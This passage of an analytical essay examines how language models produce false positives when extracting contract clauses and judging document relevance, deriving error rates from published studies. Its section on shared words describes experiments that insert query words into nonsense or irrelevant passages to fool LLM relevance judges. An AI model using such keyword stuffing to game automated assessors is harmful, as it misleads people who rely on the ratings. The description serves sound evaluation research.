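Models can also report fallacies in text that contains hardly any argument. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) mixed 502 sound, ordinary sentences from the web with fallacious ones and asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, to find the fallacies. All nine missed almost no real fallacies but had high false-positive rates, and models that reason step by step tended to have more false positives. Claude 3.7, for example, flagged the advice that beginners should start on a flat board as too general. The paper suggests that a model asked about fallacies may respond as if the text contains one, which would produce false positives in any kind of text.

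Results on propaganda are similarly hard to apply to topic extraction. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a trained detector wrongly flagged none of the non-propaganda articles written by GPT-4o, 14.4% of those by Llama 3.1 and 24.5% of those by Mistral 3. The flagged Llama articles used an average of 2.6 rhetorical techniques, compared with 2.2 for the others. Persuasive language may have caused some of the false positives, but the detector was designed to detect such language.

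### An experiment that would decide the matter

Hossain and colleagues could start with the texts they already have. Some of their political articles must be about as long as some of their news reports, and both kinds come in pairs about one event. If models abstained equally often on articles and reports of the same length, argumentative content would be an unlikely cause of the gap.

A proper test would need texts written for the purpose. Writers could use one set of facts to produce a plain report, a one-sided argument and an argument with concessions and rebuttals, all of the same length. Human readers would check that no version mentioned or implied the topics meant to be absent. Each model would then receive the same requests for all three versions. Some requests should be for topics that are present, to measure how often the models miss evidence.

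Writers would also need longer versions of the same texts to measure the effect of length separately. The added sentences should be unrelated to the requests, because related ones would also add near-miss text. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) used a similar control, replacing related filler passages with unrelated ones of the same length. A Qwen model's accuracy rose by 4.5 points with 50-word passages but did not rise with 80-word passages. That test measured correct answers rather than abstention.

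The experiment would need only about 470 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a false-positive rate that is five points higher on arguments than on plain reports, at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that the model abstains on one version but not the other in 15% of pairs. If the rate rose only in the versions with concessions and rebuttals, mentions of rejected points would be the likely cause. If it rose only with length, a user could expect as many false positives from a long plain report as from a long opinion piece.

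## Contracts that lack the clause asked for

Commercial contracts are long but contain almost no argument, so they offer another way to test whether length or argument causes false positives. They are also a realistic case, because before one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers search the seller's contracts for clauses that could cause trouble, such as a promise not to compete. Most contracts lack most of these clauses.

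The Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (*CUAD*; Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) contains 510 contracts that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Every passage that belongs to one of 41 clause types, from governing law to the right to audit the other party's books, is labelled. The dataset has 13,101 labelled passages, but those for any one clause type make up only about 0.25% of a contract on average.

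Most tests use a fixed subset of 102 contracts, with one question per clause type for each contract, or 4,182 questions in total. Of these, 1,244 have at least one labelled passage and 2,938 (70%) are absent cases. A governing-law clause appears in 83 of the contracts, but only one contract requires a party to deposit its source code with a third party, and none restricts price changes. Three quarters of the absent cases come from 25 clause types that each appear in at most 26 contracts. Every contract has a title and named parties, so these two types have no absent cases.

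### How reliable the absent labels are

Law students labelled the contracts after 70 to 100 hours of training, then ran keyword searches for clauses they had missed. Experienced lawyers reviewed the results. Lawyers and students then used a contract-review program to list unlabelled passages that it assigned to a clause type. They added the correct ones to the labels and repeated the process until nearly everything on the list was wrong. This step targeted overlooked clauses, the labelling error that matters most for contracts marked as lacking a clause.

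Haque and Singh (2024), in *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, checked some of the contracts by hand and found that the labels often missed relevant text for two clause types, duties after termination and termination without cause. They give no count, and the missed text may have been in contracts that already had another passage labelled for the same clause type, so those contracts would not have counted as lacking the clause. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, excludes CUAD partly because its labels are inconsistent. For example, the label for the parties to a contract is sometimes a company's name and sometimes a whole sentence. This makes it harder to score the passages a model returns, but it has little bearing on whether a clause is absent.

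### The false-positive rates behind ContractEval's scores

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 model configurations on the 102 contracts in August 2025. Four were proprietary and 15 were open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, some of them in several versions. The prompt told the model to act as a junior legal assistant and included the full contract and a question such as "On what date is the contract effective?" The model had to return only the sentences that answered the question, or reply "no related clause".

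Liu and colleagues report how often each model wrongly replied that a contract had no relevant clause, an error they call "laziness". Gemma 3 4B never made this error, which they describe as "an impressive result for a smaller open-source model". But a program that returned some text for every question would never make it either, and they do not publish the false-positive rates needed to tell the two apart.

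The rates can be worked out from two scores that they do publish, F1 and F2. F2 combines precision and recall as F1 does but gives recall more weight. Written as reciprocals, with P for precision and R for recall, the two definitions are

$$\frac{2}{F_1} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{R} \qquad \frac{5}{F_2} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{4}{R}$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves 3/R, so

$$R = \frac{3}{5/F_2 - 2/F_1} \qquad \frac{1}{P} = \frac{2}{F_1} - \frac{1}{R}$$

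The last step depends on an unusual scoring rule. When a contract has the clause, Liu and colleagues count any unsuccessful response as a miss, even if the model returned the wrong passage. They count false positives only on absent cases. The number of correct responses is therefore 1,244R, the number of false positives is 1,244R(1/P − 1), and

$$\text{false-positive rate} = R\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right) \times \frac{1{,}244}{2{,}938}$$

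Gemma 3 4B has an F1 of 0.188 and an F2 of 0.246, which imply a recall of 0.31 and a precision of 0.135, or 6.41 false positives per true positive. Multiplying the recall by 6.41 and by 0.423, the ratio of positive to negative examples, gives a false-positive rate of 84%.

The table compares the published rates of missed evidence with false-positive rates derived in this way. The derived rates are approximate and do not appear in the paper. The Qwen3 figures are for the models with step-by-step "thinking" switched off.

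| Model | Missed evidence (published) | False-positive rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.2% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 3.7% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 distilled into Qwen3 8B | 10.0% | 20% |
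| Qwen3 4B | 21.1% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.4% | 11% |

Rounding in the published scores could shift most of the derived rates by up to about half a point, Gemma 3 4B's by just over one point, and the distilled Qwen 7B's by about three. The calculation also assumes that Liu and colleagues computed F1 and F2 over all the questions together, as their definitions imply, rather than averaging scores across clause types. They give the number of questions as 4,128, probably a misprint for 4,182 (41 times 102). Their rate of missed evidence must be a share of the 1,244 questions that have a clause to miss, although their definition could be read as a share of all questions. Those 1,244 are only 29.7% of the total, and one configuration has a rate of 30.6%.

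Gemma 3 4B missed nothing because it returned text in nearly every case, including about 2,470 of the 2,938 where the contract lacked the clause. Only about 385 of its roughly 3,710 extractions contained a whole labelled passage. Qwen3 8B has the lowest false-positive rate in the table but does badly on "laziness".

F2 also rewards over-extraction. A response counts as correct if it covers the labelled passage, however much else it includes, so a program that returned the entire contract every time would have perfect recall and a precision of 29.7%. Its F2 would be 0.679, just above the best published score, GPT-4.1 mini's 0.678. Such a program would do very badly on the separate measure of word overlap that Liu and colleagues report.

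Labelling errors cannot explain the high rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned text for about 1,410 questions with no labelled clause, which is more than the total number of questions that have one. Qwen3 8B returned text for only about 180 of the same questions with no labelled clause.

### Model size, and how readily a model returns text

Gemma 3's false-positive rate fell from 84% at 4B to 35% at 12B. Qwen3's fell from 13% at 4B to 6% at 8B, then rose to 11% at 14B. The rates of the two 4B models differ more than those of any two sizes within a series, so knowing that a model has 4 billion parameters doesn't help much in predicting how often it will abstain.

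These results support the suspicion that one or two models, rather than size, caused the drop in abstention at 12–14B in the AspectSim test. The 4–8B group in that test included Qwen3 4B and 8B, which both abstain often on contracts. The 12–14B group included Gemma 3 12B, which abstains less often on contracts, and a 14B version of the distilled DeepSeek model whose 7B version has a 70% false-positive rate on them. The two tests used different texts and prompts, so this is not proof.

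A low false-positive rate can mean that a model is good at recognising absent clauses, or just that it seldom returns anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, has a measure that helps to separate the two:

$$d' = z(1 - \text{missed evidence}) - z(\text{false-positive rate})$$

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ is 0 for a model that returns text equally often whether or not the clause is there, and about 2 for one that returns text in 84% of cases where the clause is present and 16% where it is absent. The measure depends only on whether the model returned something, not on whether it chose the right passage, and it assumes that bell curves describe the model's behaviour. Differences of about 0.1 mean little.

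On the figures above, d′ is 2.3 for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. These four models could tell present clauses from absent ones about equally well. Their false-positive rates range from 20% to 48% mainly because some return text more readily than others. Llama 3.1 8B has the same false-positive rate as GPT-4.1 but misses three times as much evidence, and its d′ is only 1.6. The distilled Qwen 7B has the lowest, at 1.3. (The measure is undefined for Gemma 3 4B, because it missed nothing.)

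With thinking turned off, Qwen3's d′ rises from 2.0 at 4B to 2.2 at 8B and stays there at 14B. The larger models therefore recognise absent clauses somewhat better, with most of the gain coming by 8B. The 14B model produced more false positives than the 8B model but also missed less evidence, so the increase reflects a greater tendency to return text.

### The effect of thinking mode

Liu and colleagues ran each Qwen3 model with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it responds. They also tested two compressed versions of the 8B model, FP8 and AWQ, which need about half and a quarter of the original's memory, respectively. The false-positive rates in this table are again derived.

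| Model | Missed evidence, no thinking | Missed evidence, thinking | False positives, no thinking | False positives, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 21.1% | 19.8% | 13% | 8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 11.0% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B FP8 | 28.5% | 10.5% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ | 30.6% | 12.5% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.4% | 11.7% | 11% | 12% |

Thinking cut missed evidence by more than half in all three versions of the 8B model but at least doubled false positives. These models mostly became more likely to return text. At 14B, missed evidence fell by nearly six points and false positives rose by only one, and at 4B both rates fell. Thinking raised d′ at every size, to 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 for the uncompressed models. Compression without thinking raised missed evidence by four to six points and left false positives at about 6%.

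Thinking also lowered F1 in most of these models, sometimes sharply. For the 4B model, F1 fell from 0.411 to 0.075. Liu and colleagues suggest that thinking may lead models to over-explain or include irrelevant clauses. The derived figures don't support this explanation, at least for the 4B model, whose false-positive rate fell. Its recall dropped from 34% to 5% even though it replied "no related clause" slightly less often, so in most cases where the clause was present, it must have returned text that did not contain the whole labelled passage. It may have quoted too little, chosen the wrong passage or altered the wording.

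### An extractor tuned to find almost everything

Tekin studied how a system's setting, and not just its model, produces false positives. The model was RoBERTa, a small 2019 language model that marks stretches of text instead of writing responses, and it had already been trained on CUAD. Over 99% of the text windows such a model processes in training contain no relevant clause. Hendrycks and colleagues found that models trained on all the windows equally usually learn to return nothing, so they gave the empty windows less weight.

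On the 102 test contracts, the system returned text in 1,335 of the 2,938 cases where the contract lacked the clause asked for, a false-positive rate of 45.4% (95% interval: 43.3% to 47.9%). It often returned many passages for one question, so these cases accounted for 19,562 of the 30,464 passages it returned (64%).

The rate depends heavily on the rule for setting cutoffs. The model scores each candidate passage against the option of returning nothing. Tekin used 62 contracts from CUAD's training portion to look for the highest cutoff for each clause type that would still recover 90% of the labelled passages. This rule did not limit false positives, and the system returned every test passage that scored above the cutoff.

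The rule worked as intended for 28 of the 41 clause types. For 12 others, no cutoff reached 90%, because more than a tenth of the labelled passages matched none of the candidates that the system had saved. The rule then used the lowest cutoff available, which accepted almost every candidate. The last type, source-code escrow, had no labelled passages in the 62 contracts, so the system never returned anything for it.

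The system handled missing governing-law clauses much better than missing minimum purchase commitments. It returned nothing in any of the 19 contracts without a governing-law clause and recovered 82% of the labelled passages in the contracts that had one. With only 19 contracts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 17%. Governing-law clauses use standard wording, so a cutoff can separate them from other text. The fallback applied to minimum purchase commitments, and the system returned text in all 70 contracts that lacked one. It still recovered only 81% of the real commitments.

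The false-positive rate was above 98% for 11 clause types, and no other type exceeded 75%. Those 11 types produced 942 of the 1,335 false positives. For the remaining types, the rate was about 20% (393 of 1,991), roughly the same as GPT-4.1's rate over all types. Much of the overall 45.4% rate therefore comes from the fallback and would change with a different rule. Missing labels matter less, because the overall rate would fall only to 43.2% if every false positive for the two clause types that Haque and Singh criticised were a correct extraction.

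Some clause types are also harder because contracts often contain similar text that doesn't qualify. A contract may exclude certain kinds of damages without capping the amount of liability, or charge a fixed monthly fee without requiring a minimum order. A system that selects text by topic will wrongly extract both.

Rare clause types also tend to have low F1 scores, partly because of arithmetic. Liu and colleagues report scores near zero for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B on jointly owned intellectual property. Only seven of the 102 test contracts have such a clause. A model that found all seven but had a 20% false-positive rate on the other 95 would have a precision of 27% and an F1 of 42%.

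### Tests of newer models

Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, publish false-positive rates directly. They ran four models three times on all 510 CUAD contracts. A single prompt defined all 41 clause types, and the model had to mark each as present or absent and supply the passages for those present. Some definitions also described near-miss text that should not count. The last column below is calculated from the two published rates.

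| Model | False-positive rate | Missed evidence | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 2.3 |

The false-positive rates are lower than those of the proprietary models in ContractEval, but the rates of missed evidence are higher in most cases. GPT-5.2 did not halve either error rate relative to GPT-4.1, and its d′ is almost the same. Only Gemini 3 Flash looks clearly better at distinguishing present clauses from absent ones. The prompts differed too much for a strict comparison, and the detailed definitions may have helped.

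Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, again had the fewest false positives, but it also missed the most evidence. It has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3 32B but the same d′, so the results don't suggest that it is better at recognising when a clause is absent. It returns text less often, and on clauses that set amounts, such as liability caps, it missed 52.8%.

Llama 3.3 70B's low false-positive rate on contracts also shows that long documents do not always lead to many false positives. In the AspectSim test, it and another model averaged 43% false positives on political articles of a few dozen sentences. Contracts are usually far longer, and 38 of the 102 in the test subset exceed 5,358 words, yet its rate on the full contract collection was 7.7%. Requests for precisely defined clauses may be easier to reject than requests for loosely named topics, but nobody has compared the two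 on the same documents.

Yadav and Gurugubelli also had Gemma 4 26B check its own extractions on 120 contracts. In separate roles, the model challenged each extraction, defended it with quotations, searched the contract again and made a final decision. False positives fell from 524 to 287, or from 15.4% to 8.4% of absent cases. Missed evidence also fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.4%, so the model was not simply returning text less often. The result comes from one run on one model. Yadav and Gurugubelli call the false positives "fabricated", but they do not report how many passages were invented and how many were real but misidentified.

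In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested six still newer models for Onit, a legal-software company whose own product was among them. They asked each model for 26 items of information from each of 24 other contracts. GPT-5.4 had 68.6% precision and 90.2% recall. Claude Opus 4.6 had 77.7% and 86.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.3% and 86.0%, and Onit's model 81.2% and 87.4%.

Lincoln and colleagues link their model's higher precision to fewer unsupported extractions, but they don't report a separate rate for absent items. Their contracts also provided little evidence about absent items, because a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 items in each contract. If each of the 508 labels stands for one item in one contract, only 116 of the 624 possible items were absent. GPT-5.4's scores imply about 210 wrong extractions, so at least 94 of them would have been for items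 that were present.

### What false positives cost a reviewer

False positives take up reviewers' time. Hendrycks and colleagues note that at a precision of about 30%, a lawyer reads roughly two irrelevant clauses for each relevant one. They put typical rates at large US law firms at $500 to $900 an hour. They still consider recall more important than precision here, because the aim is to find a few important clauses in a long document.

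The ContractEval results can be restated per contract. On average, a test contract has about 12 of the 41 clause types and lacks 29.

| Model | False positives per contract | Clause types missed per contract | Share of empty results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.8 | 0.1 | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.2 | 0.3 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 3.6% |
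| Qwen3 8B, no thinking | 1.8 | 3.0 | 10% |

A lawyer using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-4.1 would have about 11 more false positives to reject for each additional clause type the model did not miss. If each took two minutes to reject, the extra work would take 22 minutes and cost between $183 and $330. That is cheap when the clause could stop an acquisition, but it may not be for a routine inventory of thousands of contracts.

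The last column matters because an empty result saves time only if the lawyer can rely on it. Qwen3 8B missed a clause that was in the contract in one of every ten empty results, so a careful reviewer would have to check many of them. Gemma 3 4B's empty results were all correct, but it gave fewer than five per contract when it should have given 29.

Returning several passages per question gives reviewers more to check. Tekin's system returned an average of 192 passages per contract for clause types that the contract lacked. Tekin did not measure how long people took to review them, and grouping the overlapping passages would presumably save much of that time.

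False positives can do more than waste time. Yadav and Gurugubelli describe a reviewer who fails to notice that a reported liability cap does not exist, so the client relies for months on protection it does not have. They also warn that frequent false positives erode trust in a system. They prefer over-extraction to omission when a missed obligation would create liability, because a reviewer can see and reject an addition, but prefer omission when reviewers' time is the main constraint.

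## Encyclopedia articles that human readers judged irrelevant

On contracts, much of the difference in false-positive rates came from how readily each model returned text. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, found an even bigger difference of this kind when three models judged Wikipedia articles. They used two collections built by INEX, a research initiative that compared search systems. Human assessors had worked through articles for 68 requests in the 2009 collection and 52 in the 2010 collection, highlighting "all, and only, relevant text". An article with nothing highlighted is an absent case.

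### Yes-or-no judgements on whole articles

Each model received a request, with a description and an explanation of what would count as relevant, and classified an article as relevant or irrelevant. Saha and colleagues used every relevant article (4,858 for 2009 and 5,471 for 2010) but only some of the irrelevant ones. They merged the search systems' rankings submitted to INEX into one list per request and took irrelevant articles from three parts of each list. The table gives the share of judgements that were correct.

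| Articles | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, relevant | 90% | 61% | 57% |
| 2009, irrelevant, ranked 1–100 | 30% | 78% | 81% |
| 2009, irrelevant, ranked 400–500 | 42% | 86% | 87% |
| 2009, irrelevant, ranked 700–800 | 48% | 88% | 90% |
| 2010, relevant | 94% | 72% | 64% |
| 2010, irrelevant, ranked 1–100 | 30% | 80% | 83% |
| 2010, irrelevant, ranked 400–500 | 40% | 86% | 88% |
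| 2010, irrelevant, ranked 700–800 | 46% | 89% | 90% |

Llama accepted 70% of the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked highly, and more than half of those ranked 700–800. The two GPT models accepted far fewer irrelevant articles but rejected many relevant ones. One possible reason is that a single highlighted sentence makes an article relevant under INEX's rules, and a strict reader might reject a long article that mentions the subject only once.

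### A stricter threshold and better discrimination

As with contracts, a model may have fewer false positives only because it says yes less often. To check whether it is also better at telling relevant articles from irrelevant ones, we can add its two accuracies and subtract one:

$$J = \text{accuracy on relevant articles} + \text{accuracy on irrelevant articles} - 1$$

Statisticians call this Youden's J. A model that says yes to 70% of articles at random will be right about 70% of the relevant ones and 30% of the irrelevant ones, so its J is 0. A perfect model has a J of 1. With the highly ranked irrelevant articles from 2009, J is 0.20 for Llama, 0.39 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.37 for GPT-4o-mini. The 2010 values are 0.23, 0.52 and 0.47. The GPT models were therefore both stricter than Llama and better at telling relevant articles from irrelevant ones.

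J slightly understates Llama's performance, because Llama's very lenient threshold gives it a lower score than a moderate one would. The d′ measure used for contracts corrects for this if bell curves describe the models' behaviour. In 2009, d′ is 0.8 for Llama and 1.0 for both GPT models. In 2010, it is 1.0 for Llama and 1.4 and 1.3 for the GPT models. The gap is therefore narrower than with J, but it remains.

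On the same assumption, we estimate that if Llama were as strict as GPT-4.1-mini and accepted only 61% of the relevant articles from 2009, it would accept about 31% of the highly ranked irrelevant ones, down from 70%. GPT-4.1-mini accepted 22%. The threshold would then account for about four fifths of the difference in false-positive rates between the two models, and discrimination for the rest. For 2010, the threshold would account for nearly three quarters.

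A model's threshold can also change with the prompt. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, had nine models rate 4,222 web passages from TREC, a series of search-system tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Human assessors had rated 33% of the passages as relevant, meaning that they contained at least some answer to the query. Alaofi and colleagues publish each model's precision and the share of passages it accepted, from which the false-positive rate follows:

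$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{share accepted} \times (1 - \text{precision})}{1 - 0.33}$$

The figures below are derived in this way and are approximate.

| Model | Relevant passages accepted | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 15% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 35% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, also asked for an explanation | 64% | 15% | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 90% | 47% | 0.44 |
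| Llama 3 70B | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Command-R+ | 99% | 77% | 0.22 |

With a minimal prompt, GPT-4's false-positive rate was more than twice GPT-4o's. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, GPT-4's rate fell to match GPT-4o's, but it accepted far fewer relevant passages and its J was slightly lower.

The INEX results provide little evidence about the effect of model size. OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters its mini models have, and the three models, which come from two companies, also differ in their training and in many other ways. Saha and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini as the most advanced of the three and conclude that more capable models are more conservative. But OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, nine months before GPT-4.1-mini, and it was no better at telling relevant articles from irrelevant ones.

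Saha and colleagues also used different temperature settings, which control how random a model's choice of words is. They ran Llama at 3.0 and the GPT models at 0. They counted Llama's judgement as a yes if it gave "relevant" a probability of at least 50%. A high temperature pulls probabilities closer together but can't change which of two answers is more likely, so it probably didn't cause Llama's many false positives.

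### Highlighting passages in relevant articles

In the main part of the study, the models saw six worked examples and then had to copy out the relevant text of each article. Llama marked more than half of the article in 81% of the 2009 cases and 70% of the 2010 cases. That isn't always a mistake, because some articles are relevant almost throughout. But in 2009, people had highlighted only 52% of the text it marked, and it found 71% of what they had highlighted. GPT-4.1-mini did better, at 58% and 81%, but it also tended to mark too much. In 2010 its selections were longer than the human ones in 72% of articles.

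Precision was low where only a small part of a long article was relevant. This follows partly from arithmetic: a model that marks 60% of an article in which 10% is relevant can't have a precision above 17%. The worked examples also influenced how much the models marked. On a set of especially hard articles from 2009, GPT-4o-mini's precision was 34% when only a small share of each example article was relevant, but 16% when a large share was. (Its lead over the other two models on these articles means little, because Saha and colleagues had picked articles on which those two did badly.)

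Nobody tested highlighting on the irrelevant articles. Saha and colleagues could have treated an empty selection as a judgement that the article was irrelevant, but they thought this would make the task unnecessarily hard and that the prompt might read like a "trick-question". This concern is reasonable if the aim is to get the best relevance judgements from a model. But such prompts are common in practice, because people often search a document without knowing whether it contains anything relevant.

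GPT-4.1-mini's replies hint at what such a test might have found. When highlighting the relevant articles from 2009, it sometimes replied "No relevant information" or something similar. It did so for 19, 173 or 340 of the 4,858 articles, depending on the examples, or at most 7%. The same model had judged 39% of these articles irrelevant when asked for a yes or no. It therefore called at least 32% of the articles irrelevant in one task but returned text from them in the other.

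Asking the model to highlight passages seems to have made it much more likely to return something, perhaps because all the worked examples appear to have contained relevant text. Its false-positive rate when highlighting irrelevant articles could well be higher than the 22% it had on yes-or-no judgements. The result also supports Hossain and colleagues' decision to ask whether a topic was present before asking for the text, although the INEX prompts differed in other ways.

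### Shared words as a cause of false positives

An irrelevant article may mislead a model because it contains words from the request. Saha and colleagues tested this on Llama's judgements of the highly ranked irrelevant articles. They measured shared words with BM25, a standard search-engine score that is higher when a document contains more of the request's words, especially rare ones. The rank correlation between this score and the probability that Llama gave to "relevant" was 0.26 in 2009 and 0.28 in 2010, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that shared words were not strongly associated with false positives, contrary to what Alaofi and colleagues had found.

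The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Alaofi and colleagues compared passages that models had wrongly accepted with those they had correctly rejected. For all nine models, the wrongly accepted passages contained more of the query's words. *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, reports that each difference is statistically significant. But the differences are modest. For GPT-4, for example, the wrongly accepted passages contained 80% of the query's words on average, and the correctly rejected ones 69%. A difference of that size is compatible with a weak correlation.

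The INEX correlation may also be too low. All the articles were in the top 100 of a list made by search systems, many of which match words, so articles with few words in common with the request would have been rare. Restricting the range in this way usually weakens a correlation. BM25 scores also depend on how many words a request has and how rare they are, so pooling scores from different requests would add noise.

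Better evidence comes from experiments that add the query's words to passages deliberately. Alaofi and colleagues made nonsense passages of 100 random words and inserted the query at a random point. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of them as perfectly relevant. They also inserted queries into real passages that both the model and the human assessors had considered irrelevant. GPT-4 then rated more of these above zero, but usually only as "related", which TREC doesn't count as relevant. The insertions affected GPT-4o least, especially in the nonsense passages.

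Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated shared words from shared meaning. They put one of three sentences in front of passages that people and the model had both judged irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", the options were:

- the query itself;
- a sentence that merely listed "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words grouped together;
- a sentence that answered the query without using its words, by saying that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger.

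Gemma 3 4B gave most passages the top rating when they began with the query, and it rated the list of words about as highly as the real answer. Qwen3 8B mostly rated passages with the list of words as irrelevant. Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B were both fairly resistant to the inserted query. Most models gave the real answer only a middling rating, so the lack of shared words also made them underrate relevant text.

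Shared words can therefore cause false positives, but some models are much more susceptible than others. Gemma 3 4B also had the highest false-positive rate in ContractEval and Qwen3 8B the lowest, so susceptibility to shared words may partly explain Gemma's errors there. However, all these experiments measured ratings, and a model that rates a passage too highly may still not quote from it.

### Newer models and doubtful labels

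Later models still accept more passages than people do. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) tested two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and two Qwen3 models on TREC passages from 2019 and 2020. Given only the query, the models rated 71% of the 2019 passages as at least "related", compared with 44% for the human assessors. The 2020 figures were 63% and 32%. Even if the models accepted every passage that people accepted, they must also have accepted, on average, at least 46% of the passages that people rejected in each year.

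The models accepted fewer passages when they also had a description of what the searcher wanted and criteria for relevance, both written by a language model. They then accepted 60% of the 2019 passages and 51% of the 2020 ones, which implies a false-positive rate of at least 27%. Vague requests therefore explain only some of the false positives. In the INEX test, Llama had both a description and criteria and still accepted 70% of the highly ranked irrelevant articles.

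Yu and colleagues found that a model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether its judgement is correct, so keeping only the confident judgements is unlikely to make a lenient model stricter. On the 2019 passages, Gemma 3 4B gave its chosen rating an average probability of 98.9% when it wrongly accepted a passage and 98.7% when it rightly accepted one.

Some apparent false positives are errors by the human assessors. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) had GPT-5.1 rate the relevance of the 2019 passages from 0 to 3. The average human rating was 0.79, and GPT-5.1's was 1.03 without step-by-step reasoning and 1.23 with it. With reasoning, the model rated 94 passages 3 that people had rated 0, and Benescu and de Jong judged that it was right about 89 of them. One query asked how a McDouble differs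 from a double cheeseburger, and the passage said "One slice of cheese instead of two."

That example is convincing, but others are less so. For a query asking for an example of a monotonic function, Benescu and de Jong agreed with the model's rating and accepted a passage about a share that had grown "monotonically" from one election to the next. They also knew which rating was the model's when they decided. The 94 passages are only the most extreme disagreements. In the typical disagreement, people rated the passage 0 and the model rated it 1.

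INEX's labels may contain similar errors, and Saha and colleagues note that little is known about how well its assessors agreed. Such errors would probably not change which model appears better at telling relevant articles from irrelevant ones. For example, if a tenth of the "irrelevant" articles were really relevant, and the models treated them like other relevant articles, every model's J would be 10% below its true value.

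## Passages that are too long, or not in the document at all

Some models highlighted too much of a relevant Wikipedia article, which is a milder error than quoting an irrelevant sentence or making one up. A precision score alone doesn't distinguish these errors, but software can partly separate them by comparing each returned passage with the document.

### Comparing a quotation with its source

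If the returned passage appears verbatim in the document, software can compare its position with those of the reference passages. A passage that overlaps none of them is misidentified, and one that covers a reference passage plus a lot of other text is too long. If the returned passage doesn't appear verbatim, the model may have invented it, paraphrased the document, or just changed a comma.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, used a looser search to avoid some of these false alarms. It ignores capitals, extra spaces and the style of quotation marks and dashes. It also accepts an ellipsis if the fragments on either side appear in the source in the same order. The table shows the results of both searches on possible responses to the request for passages about photography in the Harwick Museum's notice.

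| Text returned | Exact search | Looser search | What a reader would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| "visitors may take photographs in every room except the textile gallery" | Not found | Found | Correct |
| "Visitors may take photographs in every room, except the textile gallery." | Not found | Not found | Correct, with an added comma |
| "Photography is allowed everywhere but the textile gallery." | Not found | Not found | A fair paraphrase |
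| "Visitors may take photographs in every room" | Found | Found | The exception is missing |
| "Visitors may take photographs in … the textile gallery" | Not found | Found | The opposite of the rule |
| "Adults pay six pounds and children enter free." | Found | Found | A real sentence about something else |
| "Visitors may take photographs with a permit." | Not found | Not found | Invented |

Neither search distinguishes the paraphrase from the invented sentence, and measuring shared words would rank the invented sentence higher. It scores 0.29 against the real sentence on the overlap measure used in the contract test, while the paraphrase scores 0.19.

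Zhang and colleagues had 14 models answer 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes from sections of four American clinical guidelines. The models had to follow each claim with a short verbatim quotation and name the section it came from. DeepSeek-V4-flash then judged whether the quotations supported the claim, and its verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70. The last two columns below cover only claims with at least one quotation that passed the looser search.

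| Model | Quotations found, exact search | Quotations found, looser search | Claims fully supported | Claims not supported at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100% | 37.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 73.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 76.9% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7-flash | 61.7% | 78.8% | 38.2% | 7.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 44.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 36.2% | 12.6% |

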